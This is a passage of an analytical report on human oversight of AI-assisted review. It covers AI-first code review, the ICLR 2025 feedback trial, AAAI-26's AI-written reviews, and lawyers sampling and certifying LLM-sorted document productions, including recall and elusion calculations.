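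Reviewers who prefer AI-first review for low-risk changes still have to know that a change is low-risk before leaving most of the work to the AI, but in this mode they get their first impression from the AI's summary. Yu and colleagues describe a hypothetical reviewer who hurries through a ten-line fix because it is small, although the file has a long history of bugs and the author has never edited it. An AI summary that calls such a change "a minor fix" would make that mistake more likely.

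### Trust and false alarms

Developers mostly found the assistant accurate, and several said it confirmed what they had thought or caught something they might have missed. But it also made mistakes, such as telling one developer that an import was missing when it wasn't. Another developer wondered whether it was doing what it had been asked. Developers found some of its output too long and had trouble telling important findings from minor ones in the longer summaries. Some also thought it responded too slowly for daily use.

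In the earlier interviews, one engineer said that false alarms make reviewers stop reading the warnings, so they miss the real problems among them. This is the opposite of over-reliance, but the same tool can produce both. A developer may accept its plausible comments without much thought in the first month and ignore all its comments by the sixth. An experiment that lasts for one review can't detect this change.

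When the researchers asked developers about their concerns, one feared being "a bit colored" by the assistant's suggestions and missing something else as a result, which is a fair description of anchoring. Others were less worried. One saw no real harm as long as people could opt out, and another guessed that a team that misses ten issues today might miss only two with such a tool. Nobody counted the issues that the developers missed, so we can't tell from the experiment who was right.

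One developer expected the assistant to make the biggest difference to colleagues who skim a change and reply that it looks good. This could be true, since the assistant can hardly make a careless reviewer less attentive, and its list of problems is better than no list. The assistant could also make their carelessness harder to see, because they would now submit detailed reviews.

### Preference and detection

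Tufano and colleagues measured what reviewers found, while Aðalsteinsson and colleagues recorded which mode reviewers liked. The AI-first mode may well have helped the developers at WirelessCar, as they believed, and also led developers in the earlier experiment to overlook issues, since it could have both effects in the same review.

Preference is weak evidence about detection because reviewers cannot see what they missed. In the earlier experiment, developers found about half the planted issues when they worked alone and nearly all of them when they started from the complete review, yet their average confidence rose only from 3.5 to 3.8. If developers hardly noticed this improvement, they would probably not notice a smaller loss either. The same caution applies to the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, in which 78% of respondents said that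 AI had improved the quality and speed of their reviews.

Tufano and colleagues compared AI-first reviewing with reviewing without AI, while Aðalsteinsson and colleagues compared it with on-request help. Neither experiment shows whether reviewers find more issues when they ask for the AI's help than when its comments come first, which a team choosing between the two modes would want to know.

The code also differed. A reviewer doesn't need much help to understand what a 75-line maze generator is for, but one given two weeks of a stranger's work may give up and approve it if there is no summary. A reviewer who understands the change could find more problems, even when anchored by the AI's comments, than one who doesn't understand it. So the earlier results may exaggerate the harm of the AI-first order for large changes, where the developers at WirelessCar most wanted it.

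In their master's thesis on the same work, also called *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Magnússon and Aðalsteinsson (2025) describe the experiment as semi-controlled and its findings as promising directions rather than definitive practices. That caution seems right, especially for the preference for AI-first. None of the seven employees in the first round of interviews had used AI in formal code review, and five of them later took part in the experiment, so some of their enthusiasm may have been for having any help at all.

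A little evidence from real projects favours showing the AI's comments only when someone asks for them. For one AI review tool in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, developers acted on 12.8% of the comments that somebody had requested manually and 6.8% of those that appeared automatically. But people probably request a review when they expect it to be useful and have time to deal with it, so the difference may come from those circumstances rather than from showing the comments later.

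### Separating the summary from the criticism

The AI-first mode at WirelessCar explained what the change did and also listed possible problems, but a tool could be designed to do just one of these. Most of the reasons developers gave for liking the mode concern the explanation. In the earlier experiment, developers received a list of comments on particular pieces of code, which Tufano and colleagues suspect did little to help them understand the program.

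One developer at WirelessCar proposed an order that keeps most of the benefit. The AI would first summarize what the code does, and the developer would then look for problems alone before asking the AI whether there were more. A summary can still mislead, because it has to leave things out and the reviewer may not open a file it omits. But reviewers seem less likely to stop looking for bugs after reading "this change moves the login check into a separate function" than after reading a list that appears to contain every bug.

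Tufano and colleagues also recommend showing the AI's comments only after the reviewer has inspected the code. They warn that this will not save time, which will be a serious objection for many companies. They didn't test the recommendation, and the WirelessCar developer's version is also untested.

In a fairly simple test, researchers could plant serious issues in real pull requests and randomly assign reviewers to see the AI's comments at the start, on request or after their own inspection. All reviewers would get the same summary at the start, so that only the timing of the comments differed. The comments would omit some of the planted issues and include a few false alarms. The number of omitted issues that reviewers found would measure anchoring, and the number of false alarms they passed on to the author would measure over-reliance. The researchers could then ask reviewers which order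 they preferred and check whether it was the one in which they had found the most issues.

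## Two conference trials: AI feedback at ICLR 2025 and AI reviews at AAAI-26

ICLR ran a very large trial of AI feedback on human reviews for its 2025 conference. About an hour after reviewers submitted their reviews, an AI sent many of them suggestions for improvement. The organisers of AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gave every paper that reached full review a complete AI review alongside the human ones. AAAI's trial, unlike ICLR's, had no control group, which limits what it can show.

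### How the ICLR system worked

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looked for three kinds of problem in a review: comments too vague for the authors to act on, requests for something already in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. The designers did not want the system to add new criticisms of the paper, and they did not show it the reviewer's scores.

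The system used five copies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two read the paper and the review and drafted feedback separately, so that their suggestions would vary. A third merged the two lists. A fourth, the critic, checked the feedback against the paper, checked that every quotation appeared there word for word, and removed anything petty. The fifth paired each remaining suggestion with the review comment it addressed.

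The feedback then had to pass four automatic tests, which also relied on language models. It had to suggest an improvement instead of just praising the reviewer, be addressed to the reviewer and not to the paper's authors, add something to what the reviewer had already written, and have the right format. If it failed any test, the system started over. If the second attempt also failed, the reviewer received no feedback, which happened with 829 reviews.

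Thakkar and colleagues present these tests as a guard against hallucination, but none of the four checks whether the feedback is true, which was the critic's job. The system also avoided a lot of risk by rarely telling reviewers that they had misread the paper, because its instructions allowed this only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. The vast majority of its suggestions asked for more detail or a clearer request.

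Some of the AI's suggestions changed what reviewers asked for. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Meta's Llama models. The AI pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. Another reviewer complained that the authors had applied their method to image classification but not to other visual tasks. The AI offered two example questions about extending it, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word. The criticism was the reviewer's own, but the AI had worked out what to ask the authors to do about it. This is close to judgment-grounded expansion, except that the reviewer had already submitted a complete review and could have left it unchanged.

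### What the randomised trial found

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of a paper's reviews would get feedback. This put 22,467 reviews in the feedback group and 22,364 in the control group. In the feedback group, 18,946 reviews received feedback, usually three or four suggestions each. The rest received none, either because the system found nothing worth raising (2,692 reviews) or because its feedback failed the tests. The feedback cost about 50 cents per review.

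Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback and 9.4% of the controls. Thakkar and colleagues describe the first figure as 27% of reviewers, but it is a share of reviews, and many people review several papers. The comparison also slightly overstates the system's effect, because it leaves out reviews that the system rated as already good enough. Even if reviewers revised none of the reviews that got no feedback, the rate for the whole feedback group would be 22%, more than double the control rate.

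Most of the other differences were small.

| Measure | Control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth of a review before the authors replied | 7 words | 21 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Average length of the authors' response | 807 words | 855 words |
| Average length of the reviewer's reply to it | 110 words | 116 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score after the authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
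| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

In the randomised comparison, feedback lengthened reviews by an average of 14 words. Reviews that people revised after feedback grew by 80 words on average, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback, because people who revise are probably more diligent to begin with, and those who submitted early revised more often.

Two AI researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and they preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues had picked reviews in which the reviewer adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The result is good evidence that a review becomes clearer and more specific when the reviewer follows most of the advice. It is weak evidence on whether the criticisms became more accurate, since a reviewer can explain a mistaken objection clearly.

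Authors' longer responses are also ambiguous. Thakkar and colleagues take them as a sign of greater engagement, which may be right, but longer reviews also give authors more to answer.

The feedback did not significantly affect how much reviewers changed their scores on average. Acceptance rates also did not differ significantly between papers with at least one review in the feedback group and papers with none. With groups of this size, the margin of error for this difference is nearly two percentage points, so the result is consistent with both no effect and a rise of about three points.

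### What the reviewers thought of it

The revision rate doesn't show whether reviewers welcomed the feedback or only tolerated it. Chen and colleagues surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers who had received it and interviewed nine of them. Of the 51, 40 said they had intended to revise and 29 (57%) said they did. That is about twice the rate in the trial, so the people who answered were probably unusually willing to revise. Just over half neither held nor were studying for a degree above a master's.

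On a seven-point scale, their ratings were slightly above neutral for the feedback's relevance (4.51) and for their willingness to use such a tool again (4.49). Their ratings of the feedback's usefulness (4.24) were not clearly different from neutral. More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. Chen and colleagues suggest that these reviewers were more confident in their first judgements, though they may also have had less to learn from the feedback.

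Several interviewees admitted that the AI had made their reviews clearer or more polite, but they still had a low opinion of it. One said, "I don't like this AI. It's like a critic." They thought the hard part of reviewing was judging whether the work was new, sound and important, while the AI mostly commented on how they had worded their reviews. Its comments also came after they thought they had finished.

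Survey respondents also rated whether using the AI made them feel less accountable for their reviews. The average rating was 3.63, slightly toward disagreement but not significantly different from the neutral 4. There is no sign that the feedback weakened reviewers' sense of accountability, but with only 51 respondents and answers that varied a good deal, a small effect can't be ruled out. As with the six students who tried judgment-grounded expansion, these ratings measure only what people felt.

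Chen and colleagues asked the interviewees what help they would want in future, and most did not want AI to evaluate papers. One said that AI "should not be doing the reviewing itself" but should trace a paper's ideas through earlier work so that the reviewer could see whether they were recycled. Others wanted summaries or background on unfamiliar fields. One doubted that a model could judge novelty, because its training data would not include a technique published last month.

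The line was not entirely firm. One interviewee hoped that AI would offer new perspectives on the paper. Another wanted it to check reviewers' claims for overworked area chairs, and a third wanted it to identify lazy reviewers so that the conference could filter out poor reviews. Deciding that a colleague's review is too poor to count is also a consequential evaluation, so these reviewers seem to have been more protective of their own judgement than of other people's.

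### The AI reviews at AAAI-26

AAAI-26's organisers went further and let AI write reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system produced one review for each of 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper. Each review was clearly labelled as AI-generated. The organisers did not let the system give scores or recommend acceptance or rejection, and it did not replace any human reviewer.

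OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, donated the use of its GPT-5 model. The system first converted each PDF into a text version as well, because the model misread equations and tables when it had only the PDF. It then examined the paper in five stages:

- The story stage covered the problem that the authors set out to solve and whether their evidence supported their main claim.
- The presentation stage covered clarity and organisation.
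- The evaluations stage covered the experiments, and the model could run code to check them.
- The correctness stage covered proofs, equations and algorithms, again with the option of running code.
- The significance stage compared the paper with earlier work, which the model could look up on the web.

The model then combined its findings in a draft, checked it against the paper for unsupported claims, and wrote a final version. A second model looked for offensive language, signs of bias, missing sections and details that might identify the authors. It did not see the paper, so it could not check whether the criticisms were correct. People inspected the reviews it flagged, and had also inspected output from a first batch of papers before running the rest. But they did not have enough time to compare all 22,977 reviews with their papers.

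The organisers checked 1,356 citations in a random sample of 100 reviews for invented references. They found only one citation with a mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong venue. This suggests that the reviews rarely cited works that don't exist, but it doesn't show whether they described those works fairly.

Biswas and colleagues later tested the system on 783 faults that another model had inserted into published papers. It detected 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single request to review the paper. It did best on correctness (76%) and worst on significance (45%). The stage dedicated to significance had found 53%, so the system left some faults it had found out of the final review. The test did not include human reviewers, so we don't know how many of the faults they would have found.

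### What the survey can support

The organisers invited authors and committee members, including reviewers, senior members and area chairs, to rate the reviews. The table gives the main answers about the AI reviews. The remaining respondents were neutral.

| Statement | Who answered | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI reviews were useful | Authors and committee | 53.9% | 20.2% |
| AI reviews would be useful in future | Authors and committee | 61.5% | 14.5% |
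| It found concerns that a human would have had difficulty catching | Committee | 46.6% | 21.3% |
| It overlooked points that a human would likely have caught | Committee | 49.4% | 14.0% |
| It changed my evaluation or interpretation of the paper | Committee | 13.8% | 55.6% |
| It raised important points that the human reviews omitted | Authors | 34.4% | 37.6% |

Respondents also rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest lead, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was for identifying technical errors. Respondents rated AI reviews as more prone to overemphasise minor issues, make technical errors of their own, and give wrong or unhelpful suggestions. In written comments, they most often complained that the AI was poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance.

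In the overall comparison, committee members supplied 71% of the responses about AI reviews, while authors supplied 65% of those about human reviews. If authors judge the reviews they receive more harshly than committee members do, this difference alone would make the AI look better. Biswas and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing ratings within each group, and found that authors favoured the AI more strongly than committee members did.

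People also chose whether to respond, and those with strong opinions in either direction were probably more likely to do so. The 2,009 responses about AI reviews cover at most 9% of the 22,977 AI reviews. The figures are decent evidence that many people found the reviews useful, but 53.9% is not a reliable estimate for the whole conference.

The 13.8% is harder to interpret. It could mean that the AI reviews had little influence, or that they were influential when they had something to add. It would be a success if a reviewer changed their mind because the AI found a broken proof. Senior members and area chairs, who have the most power over the outcome, gave only 129 of the committee's 1,434 responses about AI reviews.

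### Whether AI reviews are too much alike

Conferences ask several people to review each paper partly because they notice different things. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that current AI systems should not write reviews, partly because their reviews are too similar to one another, which they call a "hivemind" effect.

The researchers first examined all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, of which detection software had labelled 21% as fully AI-generated. They turned each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486 if AI had written them and 0.467 otherwise. The difference is small and depends on the software having labelled the reviews correctly.

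The effect was much larger when Baumann and colleagues generated their own AI reviews of 60 papers. Reviews of the same paper averaged 0.882 for AI and 0.811 for humans. The AI reviews also repeated phrases across papers. One of Claude's stock phrases appeared in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while no phrase in the human reviews reached 1%.

Scores of this kind reflect shared style as well as shared content, so two reviewers who raise different problems in the same bland prose will still seem fairly similar. The gap did grow when the researchers looked only at the weaknesses and questions. Comparing individual criticisms is more informative, and Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They collected human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same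 manuscripts. Forty-five scientists then rated 2,960 separate criticisms.

To measure overlap, Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. A language model judged whether both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper, and the researchers corrected the results for the model's known error rate. The criticisms matched in 3.4% of pairs from two humans and 20.9% of pairs from two AIs. The AI reviewers were models from three companies, so the overlap doesn't come only from one model repeating itself. But they all had the same instructions and a limit of five criticisms each, so they may all have raised the most obvious ones.

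Between a human and an AI, the figure was 5.1%, with a wide margin of error (0.3% to 9.0%). By another measure, one AI raised 27.1% of a given human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human raised 25.8%. Replacing one human on a panel with an AI would therefore hardly reduce the panel's variety. Replacing all three would reduce it more, because the three AIs together commented on 83% of the parts of the papers that the humans commented on but made only 46% of the humans' criticisms.

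These results are fairly favorable to AAAI's design, which added one AI review and removed no human reviewers. No human review contained 26% of the AIs' criticisms, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. An AI review can therefore add points to the human reviews as well as repeat them. The exact figures might not carry over to conferences, because conference reviewers may overlap more than journal reviewers, whom editors pick for their different expertise.

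Even with only one AI review per paper, AAAI used the same system for the whole conference. If that system undervalues a certain kind of unconventional work, it will do so for every such paper, whereas human reviewers have different prejudices. The complaint about its judgement of novelty makes this more than a theoretical worry.

### Whether they pull human reviewers together

Neither conference has shown whether reviewers write more similar reviews after seeing an AI review, although one of them could. The closest evidence comes from code review, where developers who started from the same AI review commented on a narrower range of lines.

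The ICLR trial's design makes it possible to test whether the feedback made reviewers converge. If it did, a paper's reviews should resemble one another more when all of them were in the feedback group than when none were. Thakkar and colleagues do not report this comparison. It would probably show a small effect at most, because the AI responded to points that each reviewer had already chosen, and the average review grew by only 14 words. Any convergence was more likely to be in style, with many reviewers adding the same sort of polite request for clarification.

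The AAAI trial can't answer the question this way because every paper got an AI review. The organisers sent reviewers the survey when the reviews became available to them, either with the first decisions or at the start of the authors' response period. Reviewers had presumably written their own reviews by then, so the AI could have influenced only the later discussion and any score changes. The senior members and area chairs were less protected from its influence, since they could read the AI review alongside the human ones before deciding which papers went through to the second phase.

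The 13.8% doesn't settle it either, because it includes only the changes that people noticed and were willing to report. If AAAI withheld the AI review from a random half of papers, it could compare discussions, final scores and decisions between the two halves. Authors whose papers went without an AI review might feel cheated, but the organisers could send it to them after the decision.

### What each design leaves to the reviewer

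At ICLR, the reviewer chose the points, reached a verdict and gave the scores before the AI offered any feedback. The AI could then influence the wording and sometimes what the reviewer asked the authors to do. The reviewer was still responsible for every sentence in the final review, and the area chair could question them about it. Because the AI's role was limited in this way, it could not help with anything the reviewer had missed, which may be where reviewers most need help.

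Reviewers were free to ignore the feedback, and most did. But the notice came from a program chair's address, and the program chairs could see the feedback, so some reviewers may have revised their reviews because they felt the conference expected it.

AAAI's reviewers kept full control of their own reviews and had no AI suggestions to accept or reject, but the AI made judgements that none of them had endorsed. Leaving out scores only partly limits the damage, because a long list of weaknesses still implies a verdict. It does make one kind of manipulation harder to target, because there is no AI score to raise. Baumann and colleagues found that having a language model rewrite a paper, without improving the science, raised its scores from AI reviewers by 0.45 points on average.

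The greater difficulty is that nobody could vouch for each criticism in the AI review, although the organisers are responsible for having used the system. An area chair can ask a human reviewer which step of a proof fails, but if the AI claims that a proof is wrong, the chair has to check it, find a reviewer willing to check it, or accept the claim unchecked. It would be sensible to count an AI criticism against a paper only after a human reviewer has checked it and adopted it as their own. That would take time, though less than finding the problem from scratch.

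Authors whose papers reached the second phase could do some of this checking, because they could reply to the AI review. If a chair rejected a paper in the first phase partly because of a mistake in the AI review, its authors could point out the mistake only after the decision.

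## Legal document review: lawyers who sign for what software has sorted

Nobody could vouch for each criticism in the AI reviews at AAAI-26. In American litigation, by contrast, a named lawyer has to sign the response when a company hands over the documents its opponent properly requested (called responsive documents), even if software sorted the collection and no person read most of it. The opponent sees only the documents that arrive, so a wrongly omitted document is much harder to notice than a mistaken comment on a paper or a code change.

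### Software that learns from lawyers' decisions

Lawyers have used predictive coding, also called technology-assisted review (TAR), for well over a decade. They label, or "code", a few thousand documents as relevant or not. The software then looks for features that separate the two groups and uses them to score the rest.

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012), Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, wrote what he believed was the first court opinion to approve this method. Five women had accused an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, of sex discrimination, and MSL had about three million emails to search. MSL's senior lawyers coded a random sample of 2,399, along with documents they picked themselves or found with keywords. The software then gave every email a score from 0 to 100.

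MSL planned seven more rounds. In each, its lawyers would read at least 500 documents to see whether the software was still finding new relevant ones. They would then read another random sample of 2,399, this time from the emails the software had marked irrelevant. MSL agreed to show the women's lawyers every non-privileged document it read during this process, including the irrelevant ones.

MSL also wanted to stop after producing the 40,000 highest-scoring documents, because reviewing them would cost about $5 each. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" and refused to set a cut-off before anyone had seen how many relevant documents it would exclude.

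As in judgment-grounded expansion, the lawyers judge first, but a few thousand of their decisions determine what happens to millions of documents, so their mistakes spread. In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, Peck (2015) mentions a case in which the parties discovered that some training documents they had listed as nonresponsive were responsive. He adds that the first set of documents matters much less with "continuous active learning", in which the software keeps learning during the review.

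Courts accepted TAR partly because the alternatives were worse than lawyers had assumed. Peck cites one study in which human reviewers agreed on only about 70–75% of documents, and another in which just 5% of such disagreement came from borderline documents and most of the rest from human error. In a 1985 experiment, experienced lawyers and paralegals searched 40,000 documents about a train accident. They believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20%.

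These studies are old, and the first measured the software against an imperfect earlier human review. They are better evidence that having people read every document is unreliable than that any particular program is reliable.

### Software that applies written criteria

A language model can start reviewing without coded documents. The lawyers write a prompt that describes the case and what counts as responsive, and the model applies it to each document. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) compares these prompts to the written protocol that a firm would give to human reviewers.

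Relativity aiR, a widely discussed AI tool for legal document review, scores each document for relevance and explains the score. It also gives an argument against its own decision, listing assumptions it made or facts that could reverse the decision. Such tools can also quote the passage that supports the decision.

The quotation is the easiest part to check, because the reviewer can look for it in the document and see whether the model interpreted it correctly. The explanation can also be useful, though it may not match what led to the score. Neither helps as much with a document that the model wrongly rejected, because the model won't quote a relevant sentence that it overlooked.

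The bigger change is that a language model can make the final decision on whether a document is responsive, and the lawyers may read only samples. Berman and colleagues point out that with TAR, the software usually puts documents in front of a lawyer, who makes that decision.

### Writing, checking and revising the criteria

In this invented example, customers are suing a manufacturer over heaters that overheat, and the manufacturer must hand over all documents about overheating in its K2 heater. Its lawyers begin with this criterion: "The document discusses a customer's complaint that a K2 heater overheated." They run the AI model on a random sample of 300 documents and read all 300 themselves.

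The model has rejected an engineer's email that says, "Two more melted K2 casings back from the Leeds shop." It applied the criterion correctly, since no customer complains in the email, but the criterion was narrower than the opponent's request. The model has also accepted several complaints about an older heater. The lawyers therefore rewrite the criterion to include anyone's report of heat damage to a K2 and to exclude other heaters.

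They then test the new version on 300 different documents. Reusing the first 300 would make it look better than it is, because the lawyers wrote it to fix mistakes they had found in those documents. Rio Tinto's lawyers took a similar precaution with TAR. They had an expert code a separate "control set", which they used to check the software but never to train it. They planned to repeat the training until the results were good enough, then sample the documents the software had rejected and start again if they had to overturn too many of its decisions.

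This resembles the loop for refining a single review comment, except that each revision applies to the whole collection. A revision that corrects the decision on the engineer's email may also make other correct decisions wrong, so it helps to keep every version of the criteria and its results. The parties in James v. Cerebras agreed to keep such logs, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026).

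### Estimating what the software missed

Suppose the manufacturer's lawyers are now satisfied and run the model on all 110,000 documents. It marks 10,000 as relevant, and the lawyers read these and confirm 9,000. The model's precision, the share of marked documents that are relevant, is 90%.

That leaves 100,000 documents that the model marked irrelevant. The lawyers read a random sample of 1,500 and find 15 relevant ones, or 1%. This share is called the elusion rate. If it holds for the whole pile, the model missed about 1,000 documents. Recall, the share of all the relevant documents that the review found, is then

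$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 1{,}000} = 90\%.$$

A different sample of 1,500 might have contained 10 relevant documents or 20, so the lawyers should also calculate a range for the elusion rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the standard approximation gives a range of about 0.5% to 1.5%.

| | Elusion rate | Documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable end of the range | 0.5% | about 500 | 95% |
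| Best estimate | 1.0% | about 1,000 | 90% |
| Unfavourable end of the range | 1.5% | about 1,500 | 86% |

An exact calculation, which suits rare documents better, gives roughly 85% to 94%. Either way, a lawyer who reports "90% recall" without a range claims more precision than 15 documents can support.

The sample does not have to grow much with the collection. The plan in Rio Tinto sets the sample size n by a standard formula,

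$$n = \frac{X^2 N P(1-P)}{ME^2(N-1) + X^2 P(1-P)},$$

where N is the number of documents, P is the expected share of relevant ones, ME is the margin of error, and X is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With P set to 0.5, the most cautious choice, and a margin of two percentage points, a million documents need a sample of 2,395. Three million need 2,399, the number that MSL's lawyers read.

But the margin applies to a percentage, and a small percentage of a very large collection is still a lot of documents. If MSL's lawyers had found 24 relevant emails in a sample of 2,399 from three million rejected ones, the estimate would have been about 30,000 missed emails, give or take 12,000.

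Opposing lawyers argue about these settings. In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a 2024 case that Sidley summarises, one side proposed 98% confidence with a margin of two points, and the other proposed 95% with a margin of five. For a large collection, the formula gives about 3,400 documents to read under the first proposal and fewer than 400 under the second.

They also disagreed over whether to judge the search by recall or by elusion. The choice matters because a useless review can still have a low elusion rate. If only 2% of a collection is relevant, software that rejects every document has an elusion rate of 2% and a recall of zero. That result would satisfy the 3% limit the parties agreed to in James v. Cerebras, so such a limit needs an estimate of recall alongside it.

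These figures also assume that the lawyer who reads the sample makes no mistakes. If the 1,500 documents contained 20 relevant ones and the lawyer overlooked five, the best estimate of recall should have been 87%. A lawyer who knows that the model rejected every document in the sample may well expect to find nothing relevant, which is a form of anchoring. To reduce this effect, the firm could mix in documents that the model accepted and hide the model's decisions until the lawyer has made their own.

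### What the signer certifies

Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer of record to sign, in their own name, every response to a discovery request (a party without a lawyer signs personally). Whoever signs certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "a reasonable inquiry", the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose such as delay, and is not unreasonable or unduly burdensome given what is at stake.

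The opponent can ignore an unsigned response. *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* also requires the court to penalise the signer, the client or both if a certification breaks the rule without substantial justification. The software vendor and the temporary lawyers who read the samples do not sign.

The women suing MSL argued that approving predictive coding gave its lawyers unlawful "cover", because the lawyers had a duty to certify that the production was complete. Peck replied that the women had misread the rule. The words "complete and correct" apply to disclosures, the information each side must volunteer at the start about the evidence it may use, not to responses to the other side's requests. He added that with over three million emails, no lawyer could honestly certify completeness, whatever the search method.

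In a later case, *Hyles v. City of New York et al*, Peck (2016) explained what the rule does require. An employee of New York City wanted the court to make the city use TAR instead of keywords. Peck refused, although he thought TAR was generally the better tool and would have liked the city to use it. The party that holds the documents may choose its method, and its results must be reasonable and proportional, not perfect. If the employee later showed that the production was deficient, the city might have to search again.

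Lawyers also owe professional duties that do not depend on a particular lawsuit. In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association's ethics committee applied the association's model rules of conduct to generative AI. The opinion is guidance, and each state enforces its own rules. The opinion advises lawyers to understand reasonably well what a tool can and cannot do, and to check its output as closely as the tool and the task require. It also advises that managing lawyers should set clear policies on the use of AI, and that supervisors should make sure the people under them are trained to follow those policies.

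One of the opinion's examples is close to document review. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool by hand on a smaller set and found it accurate. The opinion thus accepts sampling in principle, but it does not specify a sample size or an acceptable number of errors.

### Three rulings in eight days

In the summer of 2026, a federal court in California considered Schulte v. LinkedIn, in which LinkedIn was using Relativity aiR to make the final decisions about which documents were responsive, while people checked samples from each category. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls the court's order the first federal decision to accept this use. But the plaintiffs did not challenge the use itself, so the court did not have to rule on whether it was allowed. ComplexDiscovery's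 *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* notes that the 12-page order binds no other court.

The plaintiffs objected to LinkedIn's use of 25 search terms to narrow the collection before the AI processed it. According to Berman and colleagues, the judge allowed the filtering because feeding several terabytes of documents into the tool would have been a substantial burden, and because the plaintiffs had not argued that the terms were too narrow.

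That is a reasonable decision about cost, but filtering affects what a recall figure means. Suppose the heater manufacturer had first used search terms to remove 500,000 documents, 2,000 of them relevant. The check on the AI's rejected pile would still give a recall of 90%, but the recall of the whole search would be 75%. A lawyer who quotes the 90% figure should explain that it covers only the documents that reached the AI.

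The plaintiffs also asked for the results of LinkedIn's quality checks, including its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people who validated the AI's decisions. The judge refused. LinkedIn had already disclosed that people were checking samples, which was more than the parties' agreement required, and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what they had received.

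Two days after the judge signed the order, another judge in the same district took a different approach to a TAR review in Federal Trade Commission v. Uber. The FTC objected to the scope of the documents it was getting, and the court ordered Uber to hand over a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had tagged as non-responsive. On 7 July, a third judge entered the protocol in James v. Cerebras, which included logs and a limit on elusion. ACEDS's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) contrasts Cerebras with Schulte because the parties in Cerebras had volunteered much of what the plaintiffs in Schulte could not compel.

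There is a good argument for the refusal in Schulte. Companies have always decided for themselves which of their documents are relevant, and nobody expects them to report how often their junior lawyers were wrong. Peck warned in 2015 that holding TAR to a higher standard than manual review would discourage its use, because the parties would spend the savings arguing about it. The same could happen with language models, and a firm might measure less if it had to hand over every measurement.

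But opponents cannot easily point to a specific deficiency when they cannot see what the software rejected. They can look for gaps, such as a reply to an email they never received, but a review that misses a whole conversation may leave no such gap. LinkedIn's checks would presumably have produced some of the figures anyway, so disclosing them might not have taken much extra work. A sensible compromise would be to agree at the start to exchange an estimate of recall with its range, and to keep the prompts and rejected documents private unless the estimate is poor. Berman and colleagues, who mainly advise companies on how to protect themselves, also recommend settling disclosure in the initial agreement.

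### What a signature can vouch for

A lawyer who has read only a sample can't vouch for the decision on any particular unread document, so by signing they vouch more for the review process than for the documents. This was usually true before AI too, because the partner who signed for a large production had not read hundreds of thousands of emails and relied on junior lawyers who often disagreed with one another.

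The signer can honestly vouch that the criteria match the request, that someone competent tested them on documents not used to write them, and that a random sample was used to estimate a range for the number of missed documents. Each of these claims requires work that a court could later ask about. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) similarly argues that sampling and validation, not the tool itself, made LinkedIn's review defensible. A signer who knows only that the vendor reported good results has probably not made a reasonable inquiry.

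Language models make systematic errors more dangerous. Forty human reviewers make different mistakes, and one may notice that engineers call the overheating problem "toast" and tell the others. A model that doesn't infer this meaning from the review criteria may reject every email that uses the word, and overall recall can still be high if there are few such emails.

A random sample is also likely to miss them. If the 100,000 rejected documents include 30 emails about "toast", there is a 64% chance that a sample of 1,500 contains none. Those 30 could decide the case, while the other missed documents may only repeat what the opponent already has. Peck recognised this in 2012, when he declined to set in advance how many relevant documents the final sample could contain. He wrote that one very important document might mean retraining the software, while several that added nothing might not matter.

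The signer therefore needs to know more about the case than the recall figure shows. Before signing, the manufacturer's lawyers could ask the engineers what they call the problem, then search the documents the software rejected for those words and for messages between the people most involved. They would still read only a small part of the collection, but they would choose that part based on what a damaging omission would look like.

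## Conference rules on reviewers who use AI

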